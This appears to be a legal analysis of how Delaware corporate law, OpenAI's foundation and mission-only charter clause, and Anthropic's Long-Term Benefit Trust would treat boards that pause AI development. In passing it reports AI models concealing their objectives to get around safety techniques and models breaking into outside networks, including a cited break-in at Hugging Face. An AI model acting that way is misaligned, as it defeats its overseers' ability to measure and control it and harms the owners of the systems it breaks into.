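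Rule 10b-5, issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, covers later statements to investors, including press releases and interviews. A plaintiff must prove that the speaker knew a statement was misleading or was reckless about it, and that the statement caused the plaintiff's loss. If training stops in January and the chief executive tells analysts in February that the next model is on schedule, people who buy shares before the truth comes out could sue, even if the board had excellent reasons to stop. If the company had said nothing about its schedule, they would probably have no claim under this rule, because the US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that pure silence does not violate the rule's ban on misleading statements. Directors who know about an unannounced pause also cannot use that knowledge to sell their own shares before the news is public.

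Broad promises about safety give investors little to sue over. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* cites experts who say that Anthropic's governance structure gives it wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society. It is hard to prove that a company lied about meeting a standard it never defined. A false statement that a particular model passed a particular test before release would be much riskier.

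### Controlling stockholders

A stockholder might instead sue whoever controls the company. A controlling stockholder who uses that control for private gain may owe damages, and section 365(b) wouldn't help because it protects only directors. Under section 144, as amended in 2025, a person can be a controlling stockholder by holding a majority of the general voting power or by having the right to choose most of the board. Anthropic's Founder LLC and Trust could each qualify.

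Control alone does not give a plaintiff a case. The founders' special share and the Trust's share have no economic rights, and founders who own ordinary stock lose money in a pause along with other stockholders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus also denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. A plaintiff could argue that the mission's success is a private benefit to the Trust, since section 144 covers a "financial or other benefit" that stockholders do not share generally. That argument seems weak because the company's charter requires the directors to weigh the same mission.

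The claim would be stronger if the company paid insiders during the pause. Suppose the founders control the company, and it spends $500 million of its safety budget on a research firm they own. In the past, a controlling stockholder who wanted a court to defer to such a deal generally needed approval from both independent directors and the other stockholders. Greco and Guarnera explain that one of the two is now enough, unless the deal takes the company private. A committee of disinterested directors may approve it in good faith and without gross negligence, or the disinterested stockholders may vote for it. Without either approval, the defendants would have to show that the contract was fair.

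Under the amendment, courts also presume that a director of a listed company is disinterested if the board has found the director independent under stock-exchange rules and the director is not a party to the deal. A plaintiff needs substantial, specific facts to overcome that presumption.

In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court rejected stockholders' arguments that the amendment unconstitutionally took away the Court of Chancery's equitable power and that it could not apply to earlier deals. The section 144 safe harbor is therefore more settled than the PBC safe harbor, which the Supreme Court had not yet interpreted at the time of *Drakes Landing*.

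### Suing a board that ignored safety

A stockholder who thinks the board should have halted development has a better chance arguing that it ignored the danger than that it struck the wrong balance. *Caremark* (1996), a Court of Chancery decision, recognized that directors have a duty to oversee the company's compliance with the law, and the Delaware Supreme Court later treated a breach of that duty as bad faith. A plaintiff must show either that the directors made no real effort to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or that they had one and deliberately ignored its warnings. Gross negligence is not enough, and most such claims fail.

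Oversight claims that survive a motion to dismiss often involve a danger central to the company's business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety, although the court considered it "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let a similar case proceed against Boeing's directors over two crashes that killed 346 people. That case settled for $237.5 million.

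Anthropic would find it hard to deny that AI safety is just as central to its business. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention." Anthropic also told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result." A plaintiff could argue that directors who had read this knew their warning system was getting worse.

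The board has a good answer to the first kind of *Caremark* claim, that directors failed to set up a system for monitoring risk. According to The Standard, it has a safety and risk committee made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, and Blue Bell had nothing comparable. A committee that never met would not help, but one that regularly received test results and incident reports almost certainly would. The pause after the 2026 break-ins would help with the second kind of claim, that directors ignored warnings, because the company responded to one.

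A plaintiff would have a much better case if evaluators had told the committee twice that a model was breaking into outside networks and the directors had done nothing. Breaking into computers is illegal, and courts are far more willing to enforce oversight of legal risks than of ordinary business risks. A claim that the board underestimated a remote chance of human extinction would be harder to bring under *Caremark*, especially if no law required the company to guard against it.

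PBC law would protect directors less in a suit over an ignored warning than in a suit over a pause. The safe harbor in section 365(b) applies to decisions, and ignoring a warning is hard to describe as an informed decision. Section 365(c) should not help either, since directors of every corporation have a duty of oversight, which does not depend on balancing. Exculpation does not cover bad faith. The Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that officers have oversight duties too, so a head of safety who buried a serious test result could also face a claim.

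The stockholder would still have to show that the company suffered a loss. If a dangerous model caused no accident, there would be little to recover. If it caused a catastrophe, the loss could exceed anything the directors could pay, and Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover one. The company might also go bankrupt. A bankruptcy trustee would then normally take over the claim, and anything recovered would go to creditors before stockholders. *Caremark* therefore gives directors a reason to investigate warnings, but it cannot force them to stop before the harm occurs.

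### No known suit over a pause

No stockholder is known to have sued over the 2026 pauses, or to have sued Anthropic over its disclosures since it listed. No section 220 demand over a pause has become public either. This is weak evidence that nobody has made one, because such demands usually stay private unless the company refuses and the stockholder goes to court. Musk's cases against OpenAI concern its founders' promises and its change of structure rather than a pause.

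Anthropic does face suits from outsiders. More than 100 authors sued it in June 2026 over nearly 500 books. EIN Presswire's *Shakespeare v. Anthropic* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' side, puts the maximum statutory damages at $150,000 per work, or about $75 million in total, which is small for a company of Anthropic's size. The complaint also names Dario Amodei and alleges that he personally directed a strategy of acquiring pirated books. If the plaintiffs proved that he knowingly broke the law, a stockholder could cite the finding in a claim of disloyalty, and neither the PBC safe harbor nor an exculpation clause would protect him.

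## OpenAI: the mission-only rule for safety decisions

On safety and security issues, OpenAI's charter requires the board to consider only the company's mission and forbids it to consider what stockholders might lose. Delaware's PBC statute contains no such rule. If the charter's rule is valid, OpenAI's directors could defend a halt against a stockholder suit more easily than the directors in the earlier example of a six-month halt. But the statute requires a PBC's directors to balance three interests, and it is not obvious that a charter can remove two of them.

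### How the nonprofit kept control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its founding certificate, reproduced in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, barred it from being organized for anyone's private gain. In 2019 the nonprofit moved the business into a for-profit company that capped investors' returns. The company warned investors that they might lose everything and would be wise to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation." The nonprofit's directors also controlled the new company. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) conclude that these directors appear to have had no obligation except to the mission.

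In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a PBC in which the nonprofit would be a large stockholder without control. The investment company SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the profit cap. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge, and in May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection, whose terms appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a contract with the nonprofit.

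The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of OpenAI Group PBC, a stake then valued at about $130 billion. It also received a warrant for more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The foundation controls the PBC through a special class of shares, Class N, and would keep that control even if its economic stake shrank. As long as it holds Class N stock, it alone appoints the PBC's directors, and according to OpenAI's *Our structure* it can replace them at any time.

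Fried and Reiter report that investors other than the foundation can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months if holders of two-thirds of those investors' votes agree. Investors who opposed a pause could therefore remove three members of a nine-person board, but the foundation could fill the seats with people who would vote the same way as those removed. Microsoft could also block any such removal if votes are proportional to shares, because in October 2025 it held 27% of the company, more than a third of the 74% held outside the foundation.

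Fried and Reiter think this power has little practical effect. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of advocates that opposed the restructuring, worries about it more. The group argued in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that investors could use the power against directors who seemed too devoted to the mission.

### The wording, and whom it binds

Under article III of the PBC's charter, the board "must solely consider the Mission" on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise." It "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest." The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

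The rule binds the directors because it is in the charter. Both attorneys general also made it a condition of not objecting to the restructuring. In California it is part of a contract that neither side can end alone, and the Superior Court in San Francisco hears any dispute. The nonprofit is the only OpenAI entity that is party to the contract, so if the PBC's board broke the rule, California would probably start by asking the nonprofit why it had not used its powers over the board.

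Article III also states that directors who follow the mission-only rule comply with their fiduciary duties, and that no director or officer has "any liability whatsoever" for following it or helping others to. Including officers matters because section 365(b) covers only directors. An OpenAI executive who stopped a training run could cite this provision, while an executive at another PBC might have no similar provision to cite.

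The protection for officers may be weaker than it looks, because section 102(b)(7) does not let a charter excuse officers from damages in a derivative suit. OpenAI could reply that its charter defines an officer's duty rather than excusing a breach of it, so an officer who follows the rule has not breached that duty. A judge might accept this argument or might see the rule as an attempt to get around the statute.

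Neither attorney general's document fully defines "safety and security issues." Both count every action of the foundation's safety committee as one, and a pause after OpenAI's models had broken into other companies' systems would clearly qualify. But if the board delayed a model for six months, citing safety, and its emails showed that the real problem was a shortage of chips, a stockholder could argue that the rule did not apply and that the directors had to balance all three interests. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI has never published its own reading of the phrase. Fried and Reiter expect many AI projects to raise safety issues, in which case the rule would cover a large part of the business.

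The mission can sometimes justify release instead of a halt. A director might honestly believe that a long halt would give the lead to a less careful laboratory, or delay a medicine that would save lives, and vote for release on those grounds. The rule prevents her from also considering investors' need for revenue.

In the OpenAI Charter, a published statement of principles separate from the PBC's legal charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The attorneys general required the PBC to adopt these principles as its guide to carrying out the mission. Not For Private Gain points out that the promise would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate of incorporation. The promise would still help directors who stopped competing for that reason,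 because they could show that the company had said publicly that it might.

### The committee that can stop a release

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release without the consent of the PBC's board. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is not a PBC director, though he may attend the PBC board's meetings and receives the same information as its members. The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems," even when a model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. The California agreement also required the PBC to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security.

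The committee's power over training is less clear. It oversees model development as well as deployment, but the only halt the agreements mention is to releases. Starting a dangerous training run may well be an action "relating to safety and security" that needs the committee's approval. That depends on the contract with the PBC and on a September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority, neither of which OpenAI has published.

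A halt by the committee would be harder for a stockholder to attack than one by the PBC's board. Committee members act as directors of the nonprofit, so they owe their duties to its mission and the public. The PBC's directors would only be obeying a contract, which is an easy business judgment to defend if the contract is valid. Delaware amended its corporation law in 2024 to let corporations give stockholders approval rights by contract, after a court struck down many of those that one company had given its founder. The stockholder could still sue the foundation as a controlling stockholder, but would have to explain what the foundation gained from a decision that reduced the value of its own shares.

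Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had held up others. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee has real power to delay models, though OpenAI has not disclosed which models were involved or how long the delays lasted.

There is also evidence that the committee may be too weak for the job. Its members are part-time, and as of early September 2026 Not For Private Gain had found no sign that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the PBC. The foundation had no chief executive either. On June 27, weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a test of its models but advised that stopping the test "was not required." The committee can veto any decision it hears about, but nobody outside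 the company knows whether it heard about this one.

### Whether a charter can remove the balance

No court appears to have ruled on a clause like OpenAI's. The case against it starts with section 365(a), which provides that the board "shall" balance three interests in managing the company and does not add that a charter may provide otherwise. Section 102(b)(1) lets a charter define and limit the directors' powers, but not in ways contrary to Delaware law. Other parts of the PBC subchapter do give companies a choice; for example, a charter can remove the protection in section 365(c). The legislature evidently knew how to make a rule optional and did not do so with the balancing duty.

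The attorneys general seem to have anticipated this objection, because their documents describe the clause as "consistent with Section 141(a)." Under that section, the board manages the company unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. This clearly allows a charter to give some of the board's powers to someone else, but it is much less clear whether it also allows a charter to change which interests the directors must weigh. Section 361 adds a difficulty, since under it the special rules for PBCs prevail wherever they differ from the rest of the corporation law.

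OpenAI's best reply is that the statute requires directors to balance interests but doesn't set the weights. If directors can choose the weights in each decision, the people who write the charter can arguably choose them in advance. The clause begins "having considered the appropriate balance," which suggests that its drafters meant to strike the balance once and apply it to every safety issue. OpenAI's directors still have to balance all three interests in other decisions, such as setting prices, hiring staff or choosing products, so a judge could find that they balance the interests across the business as a whole.

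That reply has two weaknesses. Section 365(b) refers to a "decision implicating the balance requirement," which suggests that directors must balance interests each time, not just on average. And forbidding directors to consider an interest is hard to describe as giving it a weight. A charter that ranked safety above profit would be much easier to reconcile with section 365(a), because directors would still have to consider both.

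OpenAI could also argue that its investors agreed to the clause. Delaware courts treat a charter as a contract among the stockholders, and this clause has been in the PBC's charter from the start. Someone who bought shares on those terms has little ground to complain when the directors follow them, particularly after earlier putting money into a company that described investing as something like a donation. But stockholders' consent cannot validate a clause that a statute forbids. The people affected by OpenAI's conduct did not consent either, and the clause excludes their interests along with the stockholders'. They may lose little by this, because they could not have sued over balancing anyway and a mission that covers all of humanity already includes most of what they would ask for.

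In May 2025, before the terms were final, the group Not For Private Gain argued that the PBC's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless the certificate changed the default, and it assumed that a certificate could do so. Delaware's attorney general then demanded the clause. Her view does not bind the Court of Chancery, but a judge would probably hesitate to strike down a safeguard that the state had spent a year negotiating. A court would more likely try to reconcile the clause with the statute by requiring directors to inform themselves about all three interests and then decide based on the mission. That reading fits the clause's opening words, but it is difficult to reconcile with the phrase "may not consider."

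### What each answer means for a pause

Suppose OpenAI's board holds back a finished model for four months and gives up $10 billion in revenue. The minutes describe the danger in detail and do not mention the money.

If the clause is valid, a stockholder has very little to sue over. At another PBC, he might allege that the directors never asked what the delay would cost, but OpenAI's directors would be following their charter by not asking. They would still have to understand the danger, because the clause changes what they may consider and does not excuse them from paying attention. Directors who released a risky model to please investors would breach their duty, and any record of that reason would be evidence against them.

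If the clause is void, the directors have considered only one of the three interests that section 365(a) requires them to balance. They might lose the PBC safe harbor, unless a judge accepted the reading of *Drakes Landing* under which one interest is enough. If they had no conflict of interest, section 365(c) and an ordinary exculpation clause would probably still protect them from damages. It would also be hard to call them disloyal for obeying a charter that two attorneys general had insisted on. The worst realistic result is an order to make the decision again, this time considering the cost.

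A cautious board can prepare for both outcomes. It can receive the cost forecast, record that it understood the three interests, and then decide based on the mission alone. It can also ask whether the company would survive the halt. The clause forbids directors to consider the stockholders' financial interests, but solvency matters to the mission because a bankrupt OpenAI could not pursue it. This is nearly the reverse of *Trados*, since on safety issues OpenAI's directors may protect the company's finances only as a means to public benefit.

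### Directors who sit on both boards

When the restructuring closed, everyone on the PBC's board also sat on the foundation's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026, also serve on both. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that people who serve on the boards of a parent and its subsidiary owe loyalty to both. In *Trados*, the Court of Chancery treated directors who also managed venture capital funds as conflicted, because the funds stood to gain from a sale that left the common stockholders with nothing.

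A stockholder could use these cases to argue that no PBC director at OpenAI is disinterested in a safety decision, because nobody can consider only the mission in safety decisions while balancing it against profit in others.

If the mission-only rule is valid, it answers the conflict claim for safety decisions, because both boards must consider only the same mission and a director's two duties do not diverge. If a court struck the rule down, the duties would diverge again, and the directors would lose both their special instructions and their best answer to the claim. If every PBC director also sat on the foundation's board, the PBC's board could not solve the problem with a committee, and a judge might require it to prove that the pause was fair.

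Even then, serving on both boards should not by itself make a director conflicted over a pause. The funds in *Trados* were getting money, whereas the foundation would lose it. Not For Private Gain puts the foundation's stake in OpenAI at close to $200 billion, so a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the foundation almost $20 billion. It would gain only progress toward a mission that the PBC's charter also requires the directors to weigh.

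The plaintiff's best document might be the California agreement. It requires people on both boards to take annual training on their duties to each, to ensure that "their duties are to the mission, not to private or other interests." That is correct for the nonprofit and, if the mission-only rule is valid, for safety decisions at the PBC. For the PBC's other decisions, the statute requires directors to consider stockholders' interests too, and a plaintiff could claim that the training had taught them not to.

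Advocates for the mission have the opposite fear. Not For Private Gain questions whether even conscientious people can switch loyalties between meetings, and argues that the foundation's control would be effectively meaningless if its directors were loyal mainly to the PBC. The warrant may make this worse, because it pays the foundation for rapid growth. Vélez and Vince also run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. A director whose company was waiting for the next model might have a personal reason to oppose a delay, a more familiar kind of conflict than serving on two boards.

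The attorneys general required OpenAI to name, by late October 2026, at least one more director besides Kolter who serves only on the foundation's board. OpenAI had not named one by early September. This requirement protects the mission from the PBC's interests, but it does not protect a pause from a stockholder's conflict-of-interest claim. OpenAI would need directors who serve only on the PBC's board to guard against that claim.

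### What the attorneys general can enforce

Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which the Delaware Department of Justice describes as "all of humanity" in OpenAI's case. She can therefore sue the foundation's directors if they neglect the mission. Because the directors exercise their powers over the PBC as charity directors, either attorney general could in principle intervene if they kept a PBC board that ignored safety, or if the committee approved a dangerous release for commercial reasons.

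The agreements also give the states information that stockholders would struggle to get. Under the California Attorney General's agreement, senior PBC staff must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of a foundation committee must be available twice a year. The foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission or a reduction in its Class N rights. The state can hire experts to examine such a change at the foundation's expense. The PBC must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

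Refusing a pause is riskier for OpenAI than ordering one, because neither state has to own stock or prove that the company lost money.

The states could still find it hard to win. A court would probably respect the foundation's judgment about a technical risk if its directors had studied the evidence. The agreements set no fines and do not require a pause at any particular level of danger. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of the 2026 incidents, but those incidents do not prove that directors considered stockholders' financial interests. The group asks the attorneys general to require written records made at the time of each important safety decision, which would make a breach much easier to prove.

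Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory," saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Kolter's testimony seven months later about two formal delays is some evidence against that claim.

### Musk's lawsuit and other outsiders

Elon Musk sued as an outsider over the founders' promises, trying to hold OpenAI to its original purpose. A federal jury in California ruled against him on May 18, 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

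The jury's verdict on Musk's claims sets no precedent about who may sue, so it neither gives other outsiders a new way to enforce the mission nor rules one out. Ordinarily, donors and members of the public cannot enforce a charity's purposes and must rely on the attorney general. Musk had an unusually strong connection to OpenAI as a founder and early backer, so a user or a worried citizen would start from a weaker position. California's agreement did not decide his rights or anyone else's, since it expressly leaves other litigation unaffected.

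Kolter's account of the delays came out at the trial. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization." He was answering a question about safety researchers, and the nonprofit doesn't employ any, but a state arguing that the foundation had neglected its oversight would certainly quote him.

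### The argument that the guardians are too strong

Unlike most critics, who expect OpenAI's nonprofit to give in to investors, Fried and Reiter worry that it will do too much. They call its directors "self-appointed mission guardians" who choose their own successors and can override investors without answering to anyone with money at stake. They identify only two earlier cases in which such guardians had full power, and both went badly.

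One was the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the license of the company selling the ice cream in Israel. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the fight, and it settled the dispute over sales by letting the Israeli company sell the ice cream forever. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the directors hurt the investors and got the opposite of what they wanted. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

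The other case was OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, at least partly over safety, according to press reports. About 700 of 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. When a senior executive protested that the board could not let the company collapse, a director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission." Altman returned within five days, most of the board left, and several safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors. Fried and Reiter argue that the 2025 terms give the same kind of directors much the same power, and that the mission-only rule frees them from any duty that would protect investors.

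This is a serious warning for a board considering a pause. The law may protect a halt, but the company's staff and investors could still reverse it by threatening to leave. However, Fried and Reiter concede that two cases are very few, and neither was a decision to hold back a product. Firing a popular chief executive gave employees a person to rally around. The committee's two formal delays caused no revolt, and OpenAI's 2026 pauses did not bring down the company. Fried and Reiter also acknowledge that the directors may have had other reasons for firing Altman, which weakens the case as evidence about safety decisions.

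Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA makes a different criticism in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (abstract on LexBlog). He argues that Delaware designed the PBC for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, while OpenAI was a mission-driven body that used the form to legitimize profit. In his view, the resulting controls create real friction but "on the wrong triggers." The mission-only rule partly addresses this criticism because it applies to the safety decisions that the nonprofit's supporters cared about most.

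Investors who share Fried and Reiter's concerns have a reason to press OpenAI to reopen the 2025 terms, and new funding has influenced the company before. They could do so when OpenAI goes public, which it is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner. Changing article III would require the foundation's written approval, and the foundation would have to notify California 21 days before giving it. The attorneys general could then argue that a charity's directors had no good reason to give up a rule that protects the charity's mission. The foundation could respond that the company needed the money to stay at the front of the field, which is roughly what OpenAI said when it first proposed to end the nonprofit's control.

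## Anthropic: the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the votes that can override it

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent like the OpenAI Foundation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small body of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, chooses most of its directors. But Anthropic designed the Trust so that a large enough group of stockholders could change or end it against the trustees' wishes. The 2026 listing also gave the founders and employees new voting rights. An Anthropic board that halts training probably has more to fear from those votes than from a lawsuit.

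### Why Anthropic added the Trust

PBC law lets directors weigh the public's interests, but investors still decide whether directors keep their jobs. Anthropic made this point when it introduced the Trust in 2023, and added that companies often pay directors in stock. A director with the legal right to hold back a model may therefore have good personal reasons not to. The general public, unlike customers and suppliers, cannot bargain with the company for protection. To address this, Anthropic created the Trust as "a different kind of stockholder," with votes but no money at stake.

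The idea for the Trust dates from 2021, when Anthropic's first investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee." The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and lawyers used the time to rework it. The company's stated purpose in the 2021 charter, quoted in Willison (2026), was AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity." Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit.

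Anthropic created Class T stock at the close of a 2023 funding round and issued it to the Trust. The stock let the Trust elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The Trust was to have a majority within four years. Investors in that round and later ones received a board seat of their own. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who all advised Anthropic on the design, describe these steps in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

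### The trustees and their powers

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They included Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, and Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organization. Trustees now elect their successors to one-year terms, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive.

Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains from the original five trustees. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists three others: Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty in late October 2026. The Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body," according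 to the newsletter thezvi. None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, so they would probably rely heavily on other people's judgment of whether a model was dangerous.

Under an agreement with Anthropic, trustees may request any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information. It must notify the trustees before it takes certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

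The trustees cannot order a pause. In December 2023 a company spokesperson told TheWrap, for its article *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the Trust "could not remove the CEO or President (or any other employee of Anthropic)." However, directors whom the trustees elect could dismiss the chief executive if they had a majority.

Like the directors, the trustees have to consider profit. Morley and colleagues explain that the trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of people it affects. This is very different from OpenAI's mission-only rule. A trustee who announced that she would elect only directors willing to shut the company down might violate the Trust's terms.

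Most private trusts have beneficiaries who can sue the trustees. Anthropic's is a "purpose trust," which Delaware law lets people set up for an aim instead of for particular beneficiaries. The law also lets the trust agreement name someone to enforce it, and Anthropic's names the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. Those who benefit financially from a release can therefore take the trustees to court, but a member of the public who thinks the trustees have neglected the danger apparently cannot. Section 367 creates a similar imbalance for suits over balancing.

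### Changing the Trust without the trustees

The 2023 design provided three ways to change the Trust, including an amendment agreed between the trustees and the stockholders. Another was an amendment agreed between the trustees and the company's directors, but this was available only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. The limit prevented trustees from rewriting their own powers with the help of directors they had chosen.

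Under the remaining route, a supermajority of stockholders could amend the Trust without any trustee's consent, and the required percentage rose as the Trust gained power. Anthropic called this a "failsafe." It described the Trust as an experiment and argued that people rarely get such a thing right on the first try. According to Morley and colleagues, the same amendment rules applied to the trust agreement, the charter and the main contracts between the Trust and the company.

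Neither publication gave a percentage. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, later obtained copies of Anthropic's charters from the State of Delaware and posted them online. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an automated summary, dates the last stage of the Trust's phase-in to November 2024 and puts the threshold at 85% of voting power starting one year later. It also mentions an alternative that starts from 75% of certain voting common stock, apparently the founders'. Its account of that alternative is incomplete, and another group's approval may also have been necessary. The figures come from an automated reading of an old charter, so they are a rough guide to the earlier rules and may not match the current ones.

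### Who could reach or block 85%

Suppose the 85% rule applied to Anthropic's current shareholders. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) puts the number of shares outstanding after the offering at about 13.2 billion. The underwriters then bought another 147 million, which brought the offering to 1.127 billion shares, according to Anthropic (2026). The total outstanding is therefore about 13.35 billion.

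Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each of the seven founders, including some stock options. After selling a small number in the offering, the founders together own about 1.68 billion shares, or 12.6% of the company. Amazon and Google own about 9% each.

Any group that holds more than 15% can block an 85% vote. If every share counted, the founders could not block a change alone, but they could with help from either Amazon or Google. Amazon and Google could also block one together. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%, so it could never block a change alone.

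The result changes if only voting shares count, because Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, which normally has no votes. Excluding their 18% raises the founders' share to about 15.4%, just enough for a veto. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, which would add a little more. So whether the founders could protect the Trust on their own may depend on how "voting power" is defined.

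Reaching 85% would be far harder than blocking it. Even if every share counted, the founders, Amazon and Google would together hold only about 31%, so they would still need most of the employees, investment funds and small investors. A few investors angry about a six-month pause could not assemble that coalition.

The founders' alternative might have been easier. The seven founders own nearly equal amounts of stock, so reaching 75% of it takes six of them. If their approval was the main requirement, six people who worked together every day had more power over the Trust than all the outside investors did.

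### Whether the Trust had real power

Before outsiders knew the percentages, Stein-Perlman argued that the Trust might be powerless because investors such as Amazon and Google might control enough stock to easily reach the supermajority needed to override it. He thought that even if stockholders never used the override, the trustees might avoid upsetting them for fear of losing their powers. He also took Anthropic's secrecy as a bad sign, because he saw no good reason to hide a rule that protected the Trust well.

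He later softened this view after he began studying the charter and the shareholdings. He tentatively called the relevant threshold very reasonable, but he still wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, and he complained that the Trust had not replaced two trustees who had left. The 85% figure, if correct, resolves much of his original worry about investors. It does less to resolve his worry about deterrence, which depends on what the trustees believe could happen to them. It also doesn't show how easily the founders could act.

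Jesse Fried, one of the two Harvard scholars who criticized OpenAI's "mission guardians," calls Anthropic's override a "kill switch." For investors, the override is a strength because they could use it if trustees with no money at stake elected a board that was wrecking the company. Unilever had no such option at Ben & Jerry's. But investors could also use it against trustees who are right about a danger they would prefer to ignore.

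Morley and colleagues defend the override along similar lines, saying it "safeguards the interests of stockholders." They helped draft it, so they are hardly neutral. But investors did want reassurance. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He said it could not, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Anthropic had raised $7 billion, mostly from Amazon and Google, in the year before that article appeared in May 2024. Some of that money might have been harder to get if nobody could overrule the trustees.

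The defense of the override is strongest when the override is very difficult to use. At 85%, stockholders would have to agree almost unanimously that the trustees had made a mistake, and few pauses in AI development would lead them to do so. With a lower threshold, stockholders could routinely use the override to win disagreements about safety, and the Trust would add little to what PBC law already provides.

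### The charter before the listing

In October 2026 the pseudonymous writer loops reviewed the charter that Anthropic had amended the month before and found no clause that let other stockholders override the Trust (*Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). The charter allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary common stock, but only with the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. The writer concluded that any way of dismantling the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

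That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Longterm Wiki, which describes the 85% figure as a threshold for changing the charter. Anthropic may have removed the rule from later versions, or one of the two readings may be wrong. The readings are also partly compatible, because the lawyers said the same amendment rules applied to several documents, so removing a rule from the charter would not necessarily remove it from the trust agreement.

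loops pointed to another unpublished document, a voting agreement to which the Trust is apparently a party. It might limit whom the trustees can elect. If it does, the Trust could have less freedom than its Class T share suggests, even if nobody ever uses the override.

### Five classes of stock

The listing on November 19, 2026 added the founders' share and the employees' shares to the structure. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the company describes the result as having no direct precedent among public companies. The structure is unusual because the founders share control with a trust. Founder control itself is fairly common in technology, where 15 of the 31 companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

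| Class | Main holders | Votes | How it ends or converts |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No expiry date |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections of the other directors | Lapses after most founders leave |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | Lapses with Class F |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, 49.9% in total | Does not convert |
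| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |

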